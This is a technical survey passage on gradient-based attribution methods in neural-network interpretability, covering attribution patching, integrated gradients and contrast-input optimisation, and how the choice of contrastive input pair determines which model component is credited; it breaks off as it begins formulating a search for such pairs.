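# Searching for contrastive input pairs that make a gradient attribution method credit a chosen model component

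## How gradient methods score the parts of a model

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. They compare the network's behaviour on two inputs and score each part by its share of the credit for the difference. They are popular in interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute, largely because they take little compute. A person chooses the two inputs, and the choice influences which part gets the credit. An optimiser could instead search for a pair of inputs on which the method gives a high score to a part chosen in advance. No published paper appears to run this search from end to end. Related work covers comparison inputs, input optimisation, the errors of gradient scores, manipulated explanations and causal tests, and nearly all of it uses the same few formulas.

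### One pair of sentences

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final normalising step turns the logits into probabilities for which token comes next. Between input and output, the model has layers of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, while each MLP block uses a wide row of neurons to transform the information at a single position. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later parts of the model read from that sum.

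A component is any part of the network that a researcher can score and intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. It can also be a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that a separately trained network finds by rewriting those activations as a few active units. A component's activation is its value on a given input. Dividing the model more finely produces many more candidates. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models they study, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

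The usual worked example is the indirect object identification task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, devised to study GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A sentence mentions two names, repeats one of them, and breaks off where the other should come. Take this as the clean input, x, the input whose processing one wants to explain:

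"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"

The correct continuation is "Mary". The contrast input, x', is the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the correct continuation. The two sentences form a contrastive pair. The metric, M, is a single number computed from the output, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name across 100,000 sentences of this type, and GPT-2 small gave that name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

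A language model does many things at once on any sentence, such as registering that the text is English, that a name should come next, and that some names are more common than others. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) argues for using a matched pair of inputs because both sentences trigger most of this processing in the same way, so comparing them isolates the part that tracks which name is repeated. The metric subtracts one name's logit from the other's, which cancels anything that favours both names equally. A different contrast input would isolate something else. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the repetition altogether. A single pair can also include a bias towards one of its names. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to that of "Mary", roughly a third of the total difference, and it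 cancels only when one averages over the pair and its mirror image.

### Activation patching

The direct way to measure what a component contributes is to change it and see what happens. In activation patching one runs the model on x' and saves the component's activation, then runs the model on x, overwrites the component's activation with the saved one, and recomputes everything downstream. Write a for the component's activation on x and d for its change from x to x', so that a + d is its activation on x'. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the patching effect as

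M(a + d) − M(a)

where M is now a function of this one activation, with the rest of the input and the computation as they are on x. If a head carries information that favours "Mary", swapping in its contrast activation lowers the metric and the effect is negative.

Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which limits the change to chosen receivers. They found three heads in the last layers that sharply lowered the logit difference when replaced. They called these name mover heads because they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Replacing two other heads raised the difference. The full circuit, meaning the subset of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, had 26 heads. A name mover head is a reasonable example of a target component, the component that a pair search tries to make the attribution method credit.

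The swap can also run the other way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "noising" for putting contrast activations into the clean run and "denoising" for putting clean activations into the contrast run. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose component C passes on a signal only when components A and B are both in their clean state. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other is still in its contrast state. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal.

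Real models contain something like the second arrangement. GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output only when a researcher disables the regular name mover heads. A component can therefore contribute to a task and still show a small patching effect in one of the directions.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component. This is manageable for 144 heads but impractical for neurons in a large model, where each neuron counts once for every position in the text. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number at 2.7 billion for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Averaging over many pairs multiplies the number of runs further.

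Attribution patching replaces the exact effect with an estimate from the gradient. Expand the metric around the clean activation:

M(a + d) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each number in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract M(a) from both sides, drop everything after the first-order term, and what is left is the attribution score:

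M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · d

In words, the score is how steeply the metric rises as the activation moves, multiplied by how far the activation would move. A single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives the slope of M with respect to every activation. One forward pass on x gives all the values of a, and one on x' gives all the values of a + d, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Nanda estimates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, on a 100-token prompt. Patching each head separately at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, making it roughly 30,000 times faster.

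The estimate is also additive, unlike exact patching. The score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position.

Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the contrast run and patches in clean activations. Later papers more often take the gradient on the clean run and patch in contrast activations, and this report does the same unless otherwise noted. Under this convention, a component that supports the clean answer gets a negative score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value, so a large score of either sign counts as importance.

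The gradient depends only on x, but d depends on both inputs, so with x fixed, the score is a linear function of the component's activation on x'. Moving that activation further along the gradient keeps raising the score, whether or not the metric would rise with it. The terms that the derivation drops are not always small, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) warn in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimates can be far off. For this reason, researchers commonly use the scores to screen components. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of the estimate and then run exact patches from the top of the list down, which eliminates components with a high score but little effect.

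Syed and colleagues applied the same estimate to the connections between components and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). A transformer component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so an edge from u to v corresponds to one term in v's input. The edge's score is the change in u's output between the two model inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. EAP keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which prunes edges by exact patching, on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of the three.

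### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the metric at one point, and the metric may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With 2 as the input and 0 as the comparison point, the output differs by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times change gives x no credit.

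Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the contrast input to the clean one. For input coordinate i the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and x changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the difference in output. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 evaluations. Interpolation requires numbers, so for text the line runs between the two sentences' token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. This formula measures the change from x' to x, so its sign is the opposite of d's.

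The agreement with the output difference is no accident of the example. As t goes from 0 to 1, the chain rule makes the rate of change of M equal to the sum over i of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times ∂M/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ = M(x) − M(x')

An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. Attribution patching does not guarantee this, and neither does measuring exact patching effects one component at a time.

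Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with comparison point (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The first coordinate is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients gives it the function's entire change of 1. A method that averages over paths that change one coordinate at a time gives each coordinate a half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective. A fixed sum also doesn't limit any single score, because large negative scores can offset a large positive one.

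### Integrated gradients inside the network

As defined, the method scores inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units by asking how much of the attribution flows through each unit on its way from input to output. They split the gradient with the chain rule and called the result conductance. For a hidden unit y,

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dt

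The conductances within any single hidden layer again sum to M(x) − M(x'). Adding conductances from different layers makes no sense, since each layer already accounts for the whole difference.

Moving the sum inside the integral simplifies the formula, because the factors (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(∂y/∂xᵢ) then add up to the rate at which y changes as the input moves along the line. Conductance is therefore the slope of the metric with respect to y, integrated over the values that y passes through. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is equivalent to integrated gradients on the hidden layer. They used the result to compute conductance with standard gradient operations, whereas the original implementation had scaled badly.

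Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, by removing filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern) as it classified 100 images. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters out of 5,484 was enough to change the predicted label. With a rival measure that omits the change in the unit, removing the top ten filters changed the label in only 5 of the images.

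For circuits in language models the counterpart is EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It keeps the EAP score but replaces the gradient at the clean input with an average over m points on the line between the two sentences' embeddings. For the edge from u to v,

EAP-IG(u, v) = (u's activation on x' − u's activation on x) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M(z' + (k/m)(z − z'))/∂v

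where z and z' are the embeddings of x and x', k runs from 1 to m, and the derivative is with respect to v's input. Five points turned out to be enough. Unlike conductance, EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation; it does not follow the activation along the way. The two agree when the activation moves in a straight line as the input does, which in a nonlinear network it generally does not, so EAP-IG scores need not satisfy completeness.

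The averaging also makes more metrics usable. One common metric, the KL divergence, measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the unpatched one. On the clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. The gradient is not zero at points between the two inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They overwrote every edge outside the chosen circuit with its contrast activation and measured how well the circuit still did the task, on a scale where 1 matches the whole model's performance. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's did not. On indirect object identification, EAP-IG improved little on EAP. With the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled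 off near 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching effects quickly passed 0.8. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than EAP's, but its total error was not consistently smaller. Averaging the gradient seems to help most in getting the few most important edges right.

### Changing the backward rule

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), a more recent alternative that keeps the single evaluation point but changes the gradient. The method multiplies the activation change by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score back through the network by rules meant to preserve the total from layer to layer. In a transformer, this mostly means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights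 and the divisor in each normalisation step. The forward pass does not change, and the method takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with exact patching effects on 100 pairs from the indirect object identification task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. That is the most dramatic case they highlight, but RelP also correlated better in the other models they tried, with the biggest gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream.

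Methods meant to estimate the same quantity can score components quite differently. When Li and Subramani scored the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP, the rank correlation between the methods' component scores averaged 0.36. The two methods' circuits for one task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Some of the gap may come from the direction of patching, since they patched clean activations into the contrast run for RelP and contrast activations into the clean run for EAP-IG. Whatever the cause, a pair that gives a component a high score under one method may not do so under the other.

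## How the comparison input shapes the scores, and methods that optimise it

Scores depend on the contrast input as well as the method, and would do so even if every method were exact. The simplest example is a metric that is a weighted sum, such as M = 3a + b, where a and b are the activations of two components. Both equal 1 on the clean input, so M is 4. The slope of M is 3 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b everywhere, so attribution patching gives exactly the same scores as activation patching, and integrated gradients gives the same scores with the sign reversed. Apart from the sign, only the choice of contrast input can then change the scores.

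| (a, b) on the contrast input | Effect of patching a | Effect of patching b | Total change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, −5) | −3 | −6 | −9 |

The contrast (0, 1) gives all the credit to a, and (1, 0) gives it all to b. The contrast (0, −5) gives b twice as much credit as a, although the metric weights a three times as heavily. In a weighted sum, a component's effect is its weight times the distance its activation moves between the two inputs, so b gets more credit whenever it moves more than three times as far as a. A component that doesn't move scores zero, however much the output relies on it. In a real network, a and b both depend on the input, so they can't be set freely, but the choice of contrast input still determines how far each one moves.

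All the scores in the table are valid, but they depend on the contrast. M is 1 at the contrast (0, 1), and a accounts for why it is 4 rather than 1. M is 3 at the contrast (1, 0), and b accounts for why it is 4 rather than 3. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people assign blame in much the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. A contrast input is one way to specify what "without the cause" means.

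*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives an example with fruit. An image classifier may label a picture "apple" partly because the object is round, but roundness cannot explain why it chose "apple" over "orange", since oranges are round too. A good explanation of that choice should point to colour. The two contrasts for the indirect object sentence also address different questions. One is used to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", and the other, with three unrelated names, to find what the repetition contributes. Choosing a pair therefore means choosing a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The choice leads to an error only when someone reports the answer to one such question as the answer to another, or as a fact about the component in general.

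### How much scores and circuits move

Researchers first noticed the problem when they tested finished circuits. They usually measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains when they overwrite the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were alike. They differed in unit size, whether researchers replaced whole components or single connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether the intervention changed the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, and found that the faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to them.

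The comparison input affects the scores by setting the value that replaces a component's activation. As with a matched pair, if that value comes from a similar input, or is an average over many similar inputs, shared processing such as grammar stays intact, so no component gets credit for it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform.

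*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) later measured this variation by patching every connection in GPT-2 small separately for each input, on the indirect object task and on the task of naming a year later than the one in the prompt. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the exact effect across inputs was close to half its mean, so an input two standard deviations above the average would give the connection about double its average effect. The gradient estimates from edge attribution patching varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. A search over inputs could exploit both the real differences in effect and the error in the gradient estimates.

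The same study also measured how much the resulting circuits vary, using three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and mostly the EAP-IG method. It compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Resampling the original dataset 100 times with replacement gave circuits with an average index of 0.561. Fresh data of the same kind gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its index under resampling exceeds 0.8.

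Méloux and colleagues also built contrast inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The set of important components shifted as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. They treat a change in noise strength as a change in the question being studied, since weak noise picks out components that carry the effect of a small deviation in the input and strong noise picks out those that carry the effect of a large one.

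Paraphrasing seems to have little effect on those averages, but it can greatly change the circuit found for a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and in both models on two other tasks. In one case, a patch based on one prompt's circuit and meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways.

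The two studies probably disagree about paraphrasing because they compare different things. Méloux and colleagues average the scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit, and an average over several templates can stay much the same even when the circuits for the individual templates differ. Someone who works with a single pair is in the same situation as Wu and colleagues, where changing the template can replace nearly the entire circuit.

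Part of the instability comes from the scoring rule rather than the model. Wu and colleagues also scored connections by conductance, which, unlike EAP-IG, follows each activation along the path. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across sets at least as much as those chosen by EAP-IG, and often more. This result does not explain the difference between templates.

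Wu and colleagues regard a third kind of variation as mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can look terrible on a single prompt. If Q is the change in the metric from the contrast input to the clean one, they measure a circuit's error as

|1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

On one prompt the error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections, then rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Such extreme values usually occur when Q(model) is close to zero, meaning the model's output hardly differs between the two inputs. The raw difference between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. Any score that expresses a component's effect as a share of the total has the same weakness, because a pair that barely changes the output can make the share very large.

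It is hard to tell from overlap alone whether two phrasings engage different mechanisms, since two circuits with few shared connections might do the same job. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by running a circuit found on one variant of a task on the prompts of another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and counted a transfer as failed when the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own by more than sampling noise. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object retained 0.93 of the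 model's performance on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Averaging can hide this kind of difference. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts and box prompts in equal parts, the standard procedure, run on Llama-3.1-8B, returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than a circuit with no components. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit apparently contained two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not show this.

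Not every change of contrast has such consequences. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3, a model that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Each sequence contained the same segment twice. They masked an amino acid in one copy, which the model could recover from the other, and built the contrast by damaging the other copy. They compared the circuits found with four kinds of damage: replacing each amino acid with the one most similar to it, replacing half of them with the ones least similar to them, shuffling the segment, and masking it completely.

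The choice of contrast affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. All four contrasts recovered a common core of components. Swapping in close relatives gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other contrasts largely contained them. Circuits found with one contrast also stayed about equally faithful when Pomerants and colleagues tested them with another. Of the neurons found by swapping in close relatives, 83% were also found by shuffling.

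The protein result is compatible with the instability in language models. All four protein contrasts remove the repetition and leave the rest of the sequence alone, so they test nearly the same thing. Pomerants and colleagues also picked contrasts that lowered the model's accuracy by similar amounts, and they averaged scores over 500 pairs. The contrasts in the language studies differed more, in the template, the position of the answer, or the strength of the corruption. A sensible check on a single pair is therefore to build several contrasts that remove the same information and see whether the component is still credited.

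### Contrast images from another class

One can try to optimise the contrast instead of picking it by hand. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, where the common default is a black image. With that default, integrated gradients gives no credit to a pixel that is black in the input, whatever its role, because the pixel doesn't differ between the two images. A black contrast also does little to explain why the classifier chose one class over a particular alternative. On the line from a picture of an apple to a black image, the classifier's score for "orange" stays near zero, so the attribution for "apple rather than orange" is almost the same as for "apple rather than banana".

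GANMEX, the method of Shih and colleagues, replaces the black image with a realistic image of the alternative class that resembles the input as closely as possible. For an input x and a target class t, the ideal contrast is the image z that minimises

‖x − z‖ − log R(z) − log S(z)

Here R(z) is the probability that z is a realistic image, and S(z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class t given z. The distance term keeps z near the input, the R term penalises unrealistic images, and the S term penalises images that the classifier doesn't place in class t. Without the R term, the minimum could easily be an unrealistic image.

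Shih and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of solving this problem separately for each image. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Their starting design translates images between classes and normally trains another network to judge the class of the result. They replace that network with the classifier under study and hold it fixed, so that the contrasts reflect what this classifier treats as class t. They also add a penalty on the difference between input and output. On randomly coloured digits, generators trained without the penalty could change the colour as well as the digit, although colour was unrelated to the class.

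In one test, Shih and colleagues used pictures made by pasting objects onto background scenes, and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the credit should go to the part that differs. They divided the average credit per pixel in the shared region by the average in the differing region, so a lower ratio is better. Integrated gradients scored 1.591 with a black contrast and 0.747 with GANMEX contrasts. It scored 0.846 with random training images of the target class, so most of the gain came from using any image of that class. When only the scene differed, the GANMEX ratio was 1.027, so pixels of the shared object still got slightly more credit on average than pixels of the scene.

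Another test replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. An explanation that depends on the classifier should degrade as this happens. On handwritten digits, attributions with a black contrast still showed the shape of the digit, whereas those with GANMEX contrasts degraded. This result depended on having the classifier inside the GAN. When Shih and colleagues trained a similar GAN without it, the contrasts looked much like GANMEX's, but neither the contrasts nor the attributions responded to the randomisation.

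Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, train their image generators without the classifier. For every pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, which learns to translate images in both directions. They then use the classifier only as a filter, keeping a translated image if the classifier gives the intended class a probability of at least 0.8. They avoid an explicit distance penalty because an objective that rewards both a large change in output and a small change in input has to compromise between the two, and may produce unrealistic images as a result. Instead, they encourage small changes by using a generator architecture that can easily learn to copy its input.

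A matched pair of images allows a direct test. Eckstein and colleagues copied the highlighted pixels from the real image into the contrast image and measured how much of the original class's probability returned. This is what activation patching calls denoising, applied to pixels instead of components. They repeated the test with larger and larger highlighted regions and took the area under the curve as the score, where 1 is the best possible. One of their datasets consists of electron microscope images of synapses, which a network can sort by neurotransmitter although human experts cannot. On this dataset, integrated gradients scored 0.56 with its usual contrast and 0.75 with the translated one, while a random map scored 0.41. On an artificial dataset in which the class depends on which of three shapes is missing, the scores were 0.48 and 0.91, and a random map also scored 0.48.

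The comparison somewhat favours the new contrasts, because copying a pixel can only help if it differs between the two images, and a black contrast provides no information about where they differ. As a further control, Eckstein and colleagues also used the difference between the two images as an attribution map, without gradients. It scored 0.84 on handwritten digits, level with the best attribution method, and 0.63 on synapses, where the best method scored 0.79. On easy images, a good contrast was nearly enough to locate what mattered, and the classifier's gradients added information only on harder ones.

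The method needs a separate generator for every pair of classes, which becomes impractical with many classes, and it discards every image whose translation fails the filter. Eckstein and colleagues warn that this selection may bias the results, because a generator can produce mostly a few kinds of change and miss others that the classifier also uses.

### A point on the decision boundary

Another approach is to use a contrast on the classifier's decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes this, and adds that the contrast should lie among the data and be the boundary point closest to the input.

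In the weighted sum, requiring a neutral output does not determine how the effect is divided between a and b. If M = 0 is neutral, the points (−1/3, 1) and (1, −3) both qualify and both give a total change of −4, but the first assigns all of it to a and the second assigns all of it to b. The neutral point closest to (1, 1) is (−0.2, 0.6), which gives effects of −3.6 for a and −0.4 for b. Their ratio is nine to one, the ratio of the squared weights, because the shortest path to the line M = 0 runs along the gradient. Each activation therefore moves in proportion to its slope, and its effect, which is slope times movement, is proportional to the slope squared.

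For the same reason, integrated gradients gives every feature a positive or zero score when the boundary is flat and the contrast is its closest point. Morasso and colleagues count this as an advantage and use the slopes separately to find the direction of each feature's influence. But the positive signs follow from how they choose the contrast and would appear for any set of weights. The closest point also depends on the units. If a is recorded in units a tenth of the size, the metric becomes 0.3a + b, with a starting at 10, and using the closest neutral point as the contrast then assigns more than nine-tenths of the change to b. The function has not changed, so anyone who chooses a contrast by minimising distance also has to justify the measure of distance.

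To find boundary points, Morasso and colleagues use a procedure they call Informed Baseline Search:

1. Start from a data point and compute the model's probability for each class.
2. Pick a random training example from the class with the lower probability.
3. Move towards it by a fraction of the distance that depends on how far the probability is from one half, and that can shrink as the search goes on.
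4. Repeat until the probability is one half, within a tolerance.

Repeating the search gives many boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input. Moving towards real examples keeps the search among the data. This works less well where there is no data between two examples, as with photographs, where a blend of two pictures rarely shows anything recognisable.

They also want to avoid a contrast that lies beyond another part of the boundary. The line from such a point to the input crosses the boundary again, and the slopes at that crossing mix with those at the starting point. In their two-feature example, the distant contrast gave both positive and negative scores, while the closest one gave only positive scores.

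The tests used artificial data with two classes: two datasets with two features, one with three, and a set of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information. On the two-feature data, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, which computes it exactly in two dimensions, and this is good evidence that the search finds the boundary. The evidence that the resulting attributions are better is limited to comparisons on a handful of examples, with no measure like the pixel-copying score. A boundary between two classes also has no obvious counterpart in a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

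### Gradient steps towards another class

*IG2* (2024) works more like a pair search, because it builds the contrast by following gradients through the model's internal layers. It starts with a reference image from a class other than the input's. It then changes the input in a series of gradient steps that bring the model's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. The final image is the contrast, and a step-size setting controls the search.

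The method also adds up gradients along these steps, instead of along the straight line used by ordinary integrated gradients. The choice of path affects the credit too, since different paths can divide the same total differently. Features change at a constant rate on a straight line, but on the path of *IG2* a feature changes most where changing it does most to shift the representation towards the other class. The gradients at those points therefore count more in its score. This is meant to highlight features that matter to the model's representation, not merely features in which two images differ. An optimiser that adjusts both the end point and the path has more influence over the scores than one that adjusts only the end point.

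### Optimising the replacement activation

One can also skip the contrast input and optimise the replacement value directly. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) start by asking how well a model could do on a task without a given component. Replacing the component's value can do harm in two ways. It removes information about the current input, which they call deletion, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. With spoofing, a patched head might pass later layers the false information that the sentence is about someone else, or create a combination of signals that never arose in training.

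Their remedy is to replace the component's activation with a constant, the same for every input, chosen to do as little damage as possible:

a* = argmin over c of the average of L(M(x; c), M(x))

In this formula, M(x; c) is the model's full output on input x with the component held at c, and M(x) is its normal output. L is a loss that measures the gap between the two, and the average runs over the inputs of the task. Since c doesn't depend on x, holding the component at c removes all the information its output carried about x. Li and Janson start with c at the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

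No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. If one draws the replacement at random, for instance by taking the component's activation on an unrelated input, the expected loss is an average of the losses for individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. Any extra damage from another replacement of this kind must come from spoofing.

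Li and Janson measured the loss from replacing each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from setting the activation to zero, 33.0% of that from using its mean, and 17.7% of that from using its value on a random other input. By this reckoning, the extra damage from spoofing made up more than two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under each of the other three methods.

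Matched contrast inputs did much better. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss from patching in activations from the same sentence with different names, and the two methods' component rankings had a correlation of 0.907. A matched sentence shares most of its tokens with the clean one, so its activations fit with the rest of the computation. An optimiser that can change either sentence freely might lose this benefit by making the sentences less alike.

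Optimal ablation determines the replacement value, but its scores still depend on which inputs the researcher counts as the task. Suppose M = 3a + b and the loss is the squared error. The best constant for a is its average over the dataset, which leaves a loss of nine times the variance of a. Replacing b with its average leaves a loss equal to the variance of b. So b ranks first if its standard deviation over the dataset is more than three times that of a.

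### What the objectives reward

The image methods favour contrasts that look realistic, belong to another class, or leave the classifier undecided. Optimal ablation favours replacements that do little damage, which lowers a component's measured importance. None of these methods optimises for crediting a component chosen in advance, which is the objective of a pair search. Their constraints still apply, because it is reasonable to require any contrast to be close to the clean input and resemble real data.

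When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they recommended a neutral contrast, one on which the model's score is close to zero, so that the attribution describes the input alone. They also warned that a contrast can meet this condition and still distort the attribution. For example, an optimiser can make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture is the contrast for a picture of an elephant, the attribution can contain artefacts of the altered microscope. Someone could exploit this on purpose by tampering with the reference data, but an optimiser can also produce such a contrast without anyone intending it.

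Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require the contrast to convey a complete absence of signal, as a black image does for object recognition, so that the features visible in the attribution belong to the input and not to the contrast. A contrastive pair of sentences cannot meet this requirement, because the contrast sentence is supposed to carry nearly as much content as the clean one. Whatever an optimiser writes into the contrast sentence becomes part of the comparison, and the attribution score alone does not show how much of the result is due to each sentence.

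## Searching for a pair that credits a chosen component

Research on circuits usually starts with a task. For example, a researcher writes sentences that test subject–verb agreement, then looks for the components the model uses on them. Standard evaluations also start with a task. The circuit benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigns each input a fixed contrast input in advance, so that all methods are tested on the same comparisons. A pair search instead starts with a component whose function is unknown, such as one of the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, and looks for two inputs between which that component makes a difference.

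Researchers usually study such a component by collecting the text that activates it most, which shows what turns it on but not what it does to the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes both the text that activates a sparse autoencoder feature and the tokens that become more likely when the agent amplifies it. For instance, a feature might activate on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. An attribution score reflects both a component's activation and its effect on the output, because it multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the metric. A pair that gives the component a high score could therefore suggest a task for it.

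Nobody appears to have published such a search, but its objective is easy to write down, and the simplest form reduces to a problem researchers already know how to approach.

### With the clean input fixed

Suppose one keeps x fixed and searches over x' only. Write a(x) and a(x') for the target component's activation on the two inputs, and g for the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, taken on the clean run. The attribution score is

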